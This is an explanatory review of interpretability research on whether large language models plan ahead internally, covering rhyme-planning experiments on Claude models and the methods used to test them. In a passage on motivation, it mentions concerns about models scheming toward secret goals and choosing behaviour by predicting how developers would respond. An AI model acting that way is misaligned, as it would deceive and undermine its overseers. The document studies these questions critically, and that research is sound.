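# Evidence on Forward Planning Inside Large Language Models

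## What counts as planning in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. A sampling program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Language models produce all their output this way. Planning, in the everyday sense, means working out in advance which steps lead to a goal. Researchers disagree about how far language models do this, and some of the disagreement is about what the word means. It can cover anything from having a rhyme ready before starting a line to working out a delivery route for a hundred parcels.

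### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A forward pass is one run of a transformer over the text so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the forward pass in a way that a lot of later work on model internals relies on. An embedding table first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each token position keeps its own vector throughout the network, and every layer reads that vector and adds to it. The running total is called the residual stream.

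A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: at each position, several attention heads assign weights to the current and earlier positions and bring in a weighted mix of what they find there. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position by itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, associates MLPs with transforming features and retrieving facts. Writing $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and leaving out a rescaling step, the whole layer is

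$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so whatever an early layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. This makes the experiments on planning possible. If a direction in the vector represents the word "rabbit", a researcher can look for that direction, subtract it, or add it where it was absent, and then see what the model writes.

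Attention also runs in only one direction. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so a later token cannot change what the network computed at an earlier one. Software can therefore save two vectors per position in each attention layer instead of recomputing them. These are a key, which helps set the attention weights, and a value, which is the content that attention copies. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) points out that a saved pair can contribute to every later step of generation. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) treats this store as the model's memory state.

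A forward pass produces a token and also stores keys and values at every layer, which later passes can read. The model outputs one token at a time, but this doesn't determine what those stored vectors contain. They could represent a word that will appear ten tokens later, though the network has only a fixed number of layers in which to compute that representation. Elhage and colleagues suspected that part of the residual stream is often used for tokens other than the current one.

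Training a network only to predict the next token does not rule out planning, as Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) explain in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* The prediction at position 20 depends, through attention, on what the network computed at position 10, so when training adjusts the weights to reduce the error at 20, it also adjusts the computation at 10. Wu and colleagues call computation pre-caching when it is useless at the present position but helps at a later one. The rival explanation, breadcrumbs, is that the features that help predict the next token happen to be the same ones that help with later tokens.

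They tested this by training networks with the backward signal between positions cut. On an artificial task that required preparing in advance to do well, networks trained normally learned pre-caching, and networks trained without the signal failed. On natural text, small models of the GPT-2 class showed little pre-caching, but the amount was not negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. These models are all tiny by 2026 standards, so the natural-text result is weak evidence about current systems. The artificial task does show that next-token training can reward preparation.

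### Forward planning, backward planning and improvisation

Planning that a model holds in its activations and does not write out is internal planning; papers also call it latent or implicit. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for it. The model must have an internal representation of some token or concept $t$ that

- causes the model to output $t$ at a position beyond the next one (forward planning), and
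- causes the model to output a context that licenses $t$, meaning words that make $t$ fit when it arrives (backward planning).

One of their test prompts is "Someone who handles financial records is", which a capable model continues with "an accountant". Suppose a representation of *accountant* is active at the word "is". If it causes the model to write "accountant" two tokens later, it meets the forward condition. If it also causes the model to write "an" instead of the more common "a", it meets the backward condition too.

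A model can meet the forward condition without meeting the backward one. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin may already be active at "Texas", and deleting it may stop the model from writing "Austin". But the model would probably have written "is" next whatever the capital was, so the representation did not affect that word. Hanna and Ameisen would not count this as backward planning, and their definition of planning requires both conditions.

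Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, make the same division between forward and backward planning, but require a causal effect on the goal token only for what they call successful planning. They define forward planning as creating representations, at earlier positions, that encode properties of a later goal token, and backward planning as using those representations to generate the tokens before the goal. In successful planning, the early representations must help bring about the goal token, and the intermediate tokens must make it more likely. Because the representations need only encode properties of the goal token, the target can be a whole family of rhymes, such as words ending in *-ight*, with the particular word still open. This flexibility suits poetry, but the definition of forward planning should include the causal requirement, because a representation can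 encode a later word and play no part in producing it.

The alternative to planning is improvisation, in which the model writes token by token and chooses the rhyme or the answer only when it has to write it. Finished text seldom shows whether a model planned or improvised. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit", it might have chosen "rabbit" before starting the line, or it might have written half a line about hunger and then picked a rhyme that fit.

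In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) test for planning by changing the model's activations. They find a feature (a direction in the activations that tends to represent one recognisable concept) that points towards a later word, the target, and subtract it at an earlier position. They call the behaviour planning only if the next token changes, at least one token between that one and the target changes, and the target disappears. If the subtraction has an effect only immediately before the target, they call the behaviour improvisation. They don't classify cases where the target is already in the prompt or where the subtraction makes the output nonsensical.

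A literal reading of this test would exclude the accountant case, because the noun immediately follows "an". The three groups agree on the idea but could still disagree about whether a given sentence involves planning, so a claim that a model does or does not plan means little unless it specifies the test used.

### Decodable information and used information

Much of the earlier evidence for planning came from probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to read information from a model's activations. If a probe can predict a word several tokens before the model writes it, the model may have planned the word, but the prediction alone does not prove it.

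Hanna and Ameisen's counterexample is a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe on its activations could predict the token ten steps ahead with perfect accuracy by learning that it is always the current number plus twenty, even though the model only needs to add two at each step. Ordinary text has many weaker regularities of the same kind. A story that mentions a pond is more likely to mention a duck, and a probe can learn that association whether or not the network has already selected "duck". Wu and colleagues guarded against this in their artificial task by probing for a quantity that the probe could not compute itself.

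Showing that a model uses information requires an intervention. *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that a probe alone shows what information can be decoded, and that it supports a claim about mechanism only once someone changes the direction it found and the model's behaviour changes as a result.

Hanna and Ameisen ran both parts of such a test. Using an earlier group's set-up, they gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. They trained a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict which of the four most common animals would appear. The probe did well on Llama-3 8B, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer. They then replaced the activations at that token, at all layers, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If those activations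 held the plan for the animal, the new animal should have appeared in the story. In every model they patched, the new animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the original animal still appeared.

This is good evidence that the probe result does not show a plan stored at that token. It is weaker evidence that no plan existed, because the patch left every earlier position intact and the model could have used those instead. Hanna and Ameisen also doubt that there was a plan because the sentences did not lead up to their animals. For example, "a small, curious" could describe a squirrel as well as a fox.

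Positive results from interventions also need careful interpretation. Adding a strong enough "rabbit" direction may well make the model write "rabbit", which shows that the direction can control the word, but not that the model relies on it without the intervention. Removing the direction is usually a better test of that.

### Three degrees of planning

The definitions so far cover holding a target, which is forward planning, and working back from it, which is backward planning. Neither requires the more demanding ability to compare several possible sequences of actions by their predicted outcomes and choose on that basis. To do this, a system must represent at least two courses of action and where each would lead, and its choice must depend on the difference. Having two candidate rhymes active at the end of a line would count as such a comparison only if the model also worked out, in some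 form, what line each rhyme would allow and picked the better one.

The field of automated planning has studied that demanding kind for decades. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, a set of planning tests for language models, describe planning as traditionally a matter of inference over a model of the world and a model of reward: what each action would do, and how good the result would be. The simplest version is the classical planning problem. In words, it consists of a start state, a goal, and a list of actions, each with preconditions that must hold before anyone can take it and effects that it has on the state. In symbols it is a triple

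$$P = \langle D, I, G \rangle,$$

where $I$ is the initial state, $G$ is the goal and the domain $D$ supplies the facts that can be true or false and the available actions. A state $s$ is the set of facts that are currently true. Each action $a$ has a set of preconditions $\mathrm{Pre}(a)$, a set of facts it makes true, $\mathrm{Add}(a)$, and a set it makes false, $\mathrm{Del}(a)$. Reiter, Gebler and Geffner (2026), in *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning*, give the rule for the next state in the standard form:

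$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{Del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{Add}(a), \quad \text{allowed only if } \mathrm{Pre}(a) \subseteq s.$$

A valid plan is a sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_m$ that starts from $s_0 = I$, meets each action's preconditions and ends in a state $s_m$ with $G \subseteq s_m$. If actions have costs, an optimal plan is a valid plan with the lowest total cost.

Suppose a van and a parcel are both at a depot, and the goal is to have the parcel at a shop. Loading requires the van and the parcel to be in the same place; it adds the fact "parcel in van" and deletes "parcel at depot". The plan is to load, drive and unload. Driving to the shop first is also legal, but it leaves the parcel at the depot, so the van has to go back for it. One can detect this mistake only by following the sequence a step or two further. Larger problems have many more choices like this, as in Blocksworld, the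 standard test domain in which a robot arm restacks blocks.

*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) lists the formalism's usual simplifying assumptions: only the planner's actions change anything, every action has a predictable result, the whole state is visible, and the world is discrete. These assumptions let a computer check any proposed plan mechanically. The standard notation, PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), puts the actions in one file and the objects, start state and goal in another. A checker can establish that a plan works but not how a model arrived at it, so a model that had memorised the recipe for parcels would pass without comparing anything.

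Arguments about goal-directed AI usually concern the kind of planning that compares options. The worry is that a system will predict how its developers would respond to different behaviours and choose its behaviour accordingly. Hanna and Ameisen give this sort of worry as a reason to study internal planning, as do Nainani and colleagues. Hanna and Ameisen mention scheming, where a model works towards secret goals. Their experiments measure something much more limited, which is whether a model represents an upcoming word or line of code and shapes a few tokens to fit it. That could be an early component of the worrying ability, but it is far from the whole of it.

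An ability to plan is also distinct from a motive, which here means a standing tendency to bring about certain outcomes across many situations, whether or not anybody asked for them. Classical planning programs have the ability without a motive. As Reiter and colleagues note, they find plans in enormous state spaces, from scratch and without any training. But they read the goal from a problem file, and if someone replaces it with the opposite goal, the same program will plan for that instead.

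A model could also pursue a goal of its own without planning. For example, a chatbot trained to give agreeable answers might push every conversation towards agreement, reply by reply, without ever comparing possible outcomes. An argument that an AI system will work against its developers generally requires the system to have both a goal of its own and the ability to plan. A planned rhyme is evidence only about the ability to plan, since the request for a couplet supplied the goal.

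## The rhyming couplet study of Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model writes the second line of a couplet by tracing part of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. They asked the model for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Taking the most likely token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

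The second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after a first line about a carrot. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, the team had set out to show that the model did not plan. They expected to find two parallel paths that met at the final word, one favouring words that made sense and the other words that rhymed. That expectation makes it less likely that they found planning because they were looking for it, though it doesn't make their result right.

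### A readable stand-in for the MLP layers

Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to several unrelated things, so a wiring diagram of neurons is nearly unreadable. In the companion methods paper, *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) address this by training a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers with features that are easier to interpret.

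Each feature belongs to a layer and reads the residual stream there. Writing $x_\ell$ for the residual stream that the features of layer $\ell$ read, their activations are

$$a_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x_\ell),$$

where JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and passes the others through unchanged. A feature can then write to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer, which is what "cross-layer" refers to. The transcoder's imitation $\hat{y}_\ell$ of the true MLP output $y_\ell$ therefore adds up contributions from all layers so far:

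$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, a_{\ell'}.$$

Training reduces the squared difference between $\hat{y}_\ell$ and $y_\ell$ while penalising feature activity, so that only a few features are active on any one token. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features across all layers, with about 235 active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so it does not capture a good deal of what Haiku's MLPs compute.

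Letting features write across layers makes the diagrams shorter. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder with separate features for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features activating one another. The cross-layer version collapsed these into features in the first layer. The shorter diagram is much easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that the real model may go through such a chain, in which case the diagram has the wrong causal structure.

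A replacement model is the original model run with the transcoder's outputs in place of its MLP outputs. Replacement models are not very accurate on their own. Ameisen and colleagues tested one built from a small 18-layer research model, using prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's top choice for the next token matched the original's half the time.

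They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. At each layer and position, they add a constant, called an error node, that corrects the transcoder's error. They also fix the attention patterns, the weights that determine which earlier positions each attention head reads, at their values from the original model's run. These steps guarantee that the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the features describe the model's real mechanism.

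Both repairs leave something unexplained. An error node affects later nodes but has no inputs, so nobody can trace where its content came from. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal.

Fixed attention patterns hide a different part of the computation, the choice of where to attend. When asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a feature that was active on the correct option, but left out how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because that step was part of the choice of where to attend. Similarly, a graph for a poem can include information that moved from one position to a later one, but cannot explain why an attention head read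 from the earlier position. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) extended the method to cover attention patterns, but appeared too late for the couplet study.

### Building and pruning an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likely next tokens. With attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear, so each connection from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has a well-defined strength:

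$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight from the source to the target. If a "rabbit" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a feature that promotes the output "rabbit" is 0.5, it contributes 2 to that feature's input. The target's total input is the sum of the contributions from all sources, and the target becomes active if this sum exceeds its threshold.

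Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the graph needs pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every connection and rescales the connections into each node so that they sum to 1. If $\bar{A}$ is the resulting matrix, then

$$B = \bar{A} + \bar{A}^2 + \bar{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \bar{A})^{-1} - I$$

adds up the influence of each node on each other node along paths of every length. The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the connections that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of connections by a factor of 500. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes.

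People do the rest by hand, labelling features by looking at the texts that activate them and merging features with similar roles into groups called supernodes. For the published case studies, Lindsey and colleagues also tagged nodes of interest so that an extra round of pruning would not remove them. The simple diagrams in the paper therefore depend on a fair amount of human judgement, but Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they could not redraw the diagrams to fit the results.

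### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The team computed a graph backwards from the output "rabbit" and found that important parts of the circuit were on the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line.

The path starts at "it", the last word of the first line. Features there activate others that represent rhyming with "eet", "it" or "et". At the newline, these activate features for candidate endings, including "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features then activate features at the position just before the rhyme that raise the probability of the output "rabbit". The full graph also contains features for earlier sounds in the word, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab".

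The mix of sounds in the rhyme group looks odd, because "eet" does not rhyme with "grab it". In a joint follow-up, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations applied the graph method to small open models and found similarly loose matches. To find a rhyme for "bent", models appeared to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with features dedicated to the right rhyme. The group could not tell whether models really find rhymes by combining approximate matches or whether the transcoder splits a single precise rhyme feature into several imprecise ones.

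The graph is consistent with forward planning, because a representation of "rabbit" exists before the line starts and leads to the word at its end. Backward planning also requires "rabbit" to influence the words in between. The team looked for this influence in a second graph, made for the word "like". In that graph, the same "rabbit" features on the newline promoted a group of comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". If the second graph is right, the model wrote a simile partly because a simile could end in "rabbit".

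Models seem to use punctuation quite generally to store information that later tokens need, which makes the newline a less surprising place for a plan. In other case studies, Lindsey and colleagues found features for harmful requests on the newlines between a user's message and the model's reply. They also cite earlier work in which models stored information about sentiment on commas.

### What a graph can't establish

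All of this describes the local replacement model. A transcoder could reproduce all of Haiku's activations on its training text through a different computation, and it would then respond differently to a change. Ameisen and colleagues checked for such differences by making the same changes in the original model and its local replacement. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean both models' activations shifted in exactly the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over subsequent layers. In a separate check on 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature in the original model.

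The graph is therefore a decent source of hypotheses, but they still need testing. To test one, the team changes the features' contribution inside Haiku itself and records the effect. Some of these tests are nearly circular. If the graph has a direct connection from one feature to another, suppressing the first will almost inevitably reduce the second when attention is fixed, because the experiment uses the same weights that produced the connection. Effects further along are more informative. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the text the model writes, which are easy to interpret and don't depend on how well the transcoder models the later steps. The couplet suits this kind of test because the intervention is at the newline and the rhyme comes a whole line later.

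### Suppressing, injecting and moving the planned word

The first experiments kept all but the last word of the original second line and measured the probability of different endings. At the newline, the team suppressed features for the planned words and the rhyme sounds, and in other runs injected different words and rhymes. These changes strongly affected the final word, as expected from the graph.

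The researchers then varied where they intervened. At one token after another, they subtracted the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature, which they had found to play the same planning role in another poem. The intervention affected the last word only when they applied it at the newline.

The same push towards "green" did nothing a few tokens later, so the injection did not work through strength alone. However, Ameisen and colleagues also normally keep attention patterns fixed during interventions. If the poem experiments did the same, an injected word could reach the end of the line only from positions that the attention heads were already reading. The test would still show where Haiku gets its planned word in an ordinary run, which is what matters for identifying a planning site. But it would not rule out that the model could pick up a plan from somewhere else if its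 attention were free to change.

The team then tested the graph for "like". When they suppressed "rabbit" at the newline, the model no longer favoured the comparison and moved to wording that suited "habit", the other candidate. This is stronger evidence of planning than the change in the last word. A model that improvised and could not use "rabbit" would probably also end on "habit", since few other words rhyme with "grab it", but nothing would lead it to change the middle of the line first.

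In the remaining experiments on the carrot couplet, the model wrote the whole second line after each intervention. Each experiment used 500 samples to estimate how often each final word appeared. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model restructured the line to end naturally in "habit". With "green" injected, it wrote a line that made sense and ended in "green" but didn't rhyme.

These results meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning. They might not pass the test used by Nainani and colleagues, which also requires the next token to change. A couplet could easily fail that requirement because "His" can open a line about a habit or a rabbit. Such a failure seems to reflect a limitation of the test more than a reason to doubt the plan.

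The strength of the interventions is a more serious concern. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of strengths somewhat ad hoc. Setting a feature to zero often changes the output too little, so they push it to a negative multiple of its normal value. They often inject inactive features at activations much higher than those features normally reach. They suspect they need such strong interventions because their features capture only part of the mechanism, which is plausible given the reconstruction error. At these strengths, suppressing the rabbit features probably did more than delete a plan, and may also have pushed the model away from rabbits. The size of the effects is therefore weak evidence of how heavily Haiku normally relies on these features.

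### Twenty-five more poems, and a hare

To test whether the newline mattered in poems beyond this one couplet, Lindsey and colleagues injected the "rabbit" and "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, which is 35 out of 50 lines if every poem received both words.

Some of the results are quite good. The poem beginning "The silver moon casts its gentle light" originally continued "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, the second line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Other results are strained. A verse about a bot named Claude, "Whose responses were never flawed", became one about a bot "Who loved to chat like a rabbit".

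One of the displayed successes is a failure by the paper's own description of the result, because the line does not end in the injected word. After a first line about grey clouds and falling raindrops, injecting "rabbit" produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare".

It could be a slip in choosing examples, or the scoring may have accepted near-synonyms, in which case the 70% is slightly too high. A more interesting possibility is that the feature represents the animal rather than a particular word for it. The "green" feature is also active on misspellings of "green", so it can't be tied to one exact string of letters. If the plan at the newline is a concept, something else has to select a word for it with the right sound. The rhyme features could have done that in the carrot couplet, because "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it" and "hare" does not. In the rain poem neither word rhymes with "fall",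 so the sound gave the model no reason to prefer "rabbit". One could test this by injecting the same feature after first lines ending in "grab it" and in "stare", and counting how often the model writes "rabbit" and "hare".

The hare also fits a simpler explanation, that the injection makes the whole line about rabbits and the last word follows from the topic. Another of the displayed lines has pages that "hop and bounce like a rabbit", which a strong push towards the topic might produce. But if the injection only set the topic, the injected word could have appeared anywhere in the line, and it came last in 70% of cases. That favours the view that the newline holds information about how the line should end, not just its subject. The topic could still have contributed, and repeating the injection at other positions in all 25 poems would help to separate the two effects.

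The injections in the 25 poems show that later positions can use an ending represented at the newline, but not that Haiku had formed one there itself. The evidence that the model uses its own plan comes from the carrot couplet, where "rabbit" was already planned and suppressing it changed the line.

### Two candidates at once

Lindsey and colleagues describe Haiku as considering multiple alternatives, and argue that it uses representations of its goals to select "goal-maximizing behavior". The first description is fair if it means that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together. The second goes beyond the experiments, because nothing in the graphs or the interventions shows Haiku comparing the lines that the two endings would allow. The data would also fit a simpler explanation, in which the first line activates both words, "rabbit" more strongly, and the stronger candidate shapes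 the second line.

Haiku appears to represent its alternatives by activating several features in parallel, which works when each alternative is a single familiar word. The authors doubt that more complex plans could work this way, because a fixed set of features cannot contain one for every possible plan. Features might combine to represent a larger plan, but the paper leaves open how they would do so.

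The same paper describes a second case in which Haiku worked backwards from a goal. When a user suggested an answer to a hard calculation, Haiku wrote out reasoning in which it chose an intermediate value to arrive at that answer. The couplet is better evidence for a plan that the model formed itself, because the model had to come up with the target word, "rabbit", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

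### How often this happens

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word, or that the model may not always plan. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations, because the graph would look much the same whether Haiku planned a word that none of the 30 million features represents or planned nothing. The figure of about half is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often Haiku plans its rhymes. The true rate could be higher, or it could be lower, because finding such a feature in a graph is weaker evidence of planning than the interventions on the carrot couplet.

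The method's success rate across all kinds of prompts is lower still, with attribution graphs giving the researchers satisfying insight about a quarter of the time. They present their case studies as existence proofs from a biased sample, because they chose cases where the tools had worked. This selection hardly affects the claim that Haiku can plan a rhyme, which needs only one good example, but it greatly weakens any claim about what Haiku usually does. Anthropic adds that the method captures only a fraction of the total computation, even on short prompts. By its account, understanding one circuit takes a few hours of human work, so examining thousands of couplets by hand was impractical.

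A group of outside researchers complained, in a project report on the funding site Manifund, that Anthropic had offered only a single piece of evidence from a single prompt. This is too harsh, because the study also included 25 other poems and several different interventions on the first one. But the complaint is right that the most important evidence comes from one prompt, the carrot couplet. It is the only case published in detail in which a graph identified the plan, suppression removed it and the middle of the line changed to match.

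Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare attribution graphs to execution traces, because a graph records how a model handled one input and does not directly give the procedure it applies to all inputs of that kind. Finding that procedure means comparing many related prompts. Outsiders cannot do this on Haiku because Anthropic has not published its weights, but they could start on other models in May 2025, when the company released software for producing such graphs on open-weights models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Maar and colleagues have since described planning circuits like Haiku's in open models, and researchers have read and swapped planned words in newer Claude models. The newline result has been harder to reproduce. In most of the smaller open models tested, changing the activations at the newline has almost no effect on the rhyme.

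## Reading and swapping planned words in newer Claude models

The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku needed a specially trained transcoder and a lot of hand labelling. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Looking for planned words with the J-lens takes much less work, because it needs no trained dictionary of features and labels every direction it finds with a token from the model's vocabulary. The team, also at Anthropic, worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, and repeated key tests on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

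### From an activation to a list of words

An older technique, the logit lens, takes the residual stream partway through the network and applies the unembedding matrix as if no layers remained. This works reasonably well near the end of the network, but in earlier layers it often gives word fragments, because later layers change how the model encodes information. The J-lens corrects for this by estimating the average effect of the remaining layers.

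Suppose someone changes the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ by a tiny amount. The final-layer vectors at that position and at later positions $t'$ will shift slightly in response. The Jacobian is the matrix that relates the small change to each shift, and the lens uses its average:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

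Gurnee and colleagues averaged each direction's effects across a thousand passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long. Averaging removes most of the effects specific to one passage and keeps those that tend to appear in all of them. The average also includes effects at later positions, so a direction can be associated with a word that the model will not write for some time.

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps, where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling step before it:

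$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The highest-scoring tokens form the readout. Each token also has a J-lens vector, its row of $W_U J_\ell$. The J-space is the set of activations that are sums of a few of these vectors, usually at most 25, with nonnegative weights. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. Readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers and become next-token predictions in the last few, so a planned word should show up in the layers between.

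The swap uses the same vectors. Let $v_a$ be the vector for the word to take out and $v_b$ the vector for the word to put in. With $V = [v_a\; v_b]$, the coordinates of the activation along the two vectors are $c = V^{\dagger}h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. Exchanging them gives

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c) = h + (c_a - c_b)(v_b - v_a),$$

where $\sigma$ switches the two entries of $c$. If an activation has coordinates of 5 for "fight" and 1 for "light", it ends up with 1 and 5. Whatever lies at right angles to both vectors stays the same. The activation itself sets the strength of the change, which is an improvement on the Haiku experiments, where the researchers had to choose strengths by hand.

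### "Coming fight" and "morning light"

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night,". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." When they swapped "fight" for "light", the model's next word changed from "coming" to "morning", and the line ended in "morning light".

This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, since the swapped-in word appeared later and changed the word that led up to it. The new line still rhymes, unlike the one that ended in "green" in the carrot couplet. It also helps that the model didn't write "light" immediately, since a crude push towards that word might well have produced "Prepared to face the light", which would have been grammatical and rhymed.

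But this is a single published example, with no success rate for a larger set of couplets. In its summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic writes that "the whole line changes" after such a swap, but only the last two words change in the published example.

The swap also acted at every token position, including the "the" just before the changed word, so it could have worked through a representation of "fight" that formed anywhere in the line. The Haiku team had intervened at one position at a time, which is how they found that the newline mattered. The example is decent evidence that Sonnet 4.5 represented its rhyme at least one word early and chose the word before it to fit. It is much weaker evidence that the representation of "fight" seen at the start of the line caused the change.

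In a somewhat larger test, the team compared three lenses on several sets of prompts where they knew which unspoken word the model should be computing. One set was poetry, where they looked for the planned rhyme at the newline. The J-lens recovered these words substantially more often than the logit lens. The tuned lens, which learns to predict the model's output, recovered almost none of them. At a newline, that output gives little information about the rhyme. The J-lens therefore finds the rhyme early in other couplets besides the fight one, but recovering a word is only the decoding half of the evidence.

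### Writing sonnets without the J-space

Another experiment removed the J-space's contents wholesale. At each position, over a band of layers, the team found the ten most active J-lens vectors and deleted the activation's component along each. They skipped the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens so that the deletion wouldn't block its immediate output.

That exception makes the experiment relevant to rhyme. A rhyme word is usually a likely next token just before the model writes it and an unlikely one earlier in the line. The procedure should therefore remove a planned rhyme at the start of the line but leave it in place at the end, where a model improvising its rhymes would need it.

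After the deletion, Sonnet 4.5's score for writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and extracting answers from a passage were almost unaffected. The drop in the sonnet score is consistent with rhyming depending on planned words in the J-space, but the score is for whole sonnets, and the deletion also removes themes, images and anything else the model holds there. Translation and summarisation, which don't need rhymes, also got much worse. In a separate test, deleting ten vectors per position in a narrower band of layers only slightly lowered the quality of short stories, so the procedure doesn't ruin creative writing in general. Counting correct rhymes before and after the deletion would be more informative than either score.

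### Spiders, ants and arithmetic

Most of the evidence that models use what the lens finds comes from questions with an unstated middle step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

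On 50 such two-hop prompts, swapping in a random replacement from the same category made the matching answer the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The vector for "ant" might contain a bit of "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly. To check this, the team also swapped the answers themselves and compared the depths at which the two swaps took effect. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, so the model still had computation to do after the middle step. The same concern applies to the couplet, because "morning light" is a stock phrase and the vector for "light" may promote "morning" directly. The team compared depths for the two-hop questions but not for the rhyme.

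In longer calculations, the intermediate values appear in order. On "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens showed 21 about 71% of the way through Opus 4.5's network, 42 about 8% further on, and the answer, 49, only in the last few layers. The team then changed each value by a different method, adding the average difference between activations for two numbers. Each change altered the answer at about the depth where the lens had shown that value. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 favoured the answer 70 (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 favoured 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The model evidently applied the remaining operations to whatever value it was given.

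These chains resemble planning in an important way, because the model computes a result and uses it without writing it. People do the same when they follow a delivery plan in their head and work out where the van will be after each move. But the sum determines every step, so the model has no alternatives to weigh. The model also uses the intermediate values for the very next token, so it doesn't have to hold anything for later or prepare for a later word. A planned rhyme is further ahead and doesn't depend on a long calculation.

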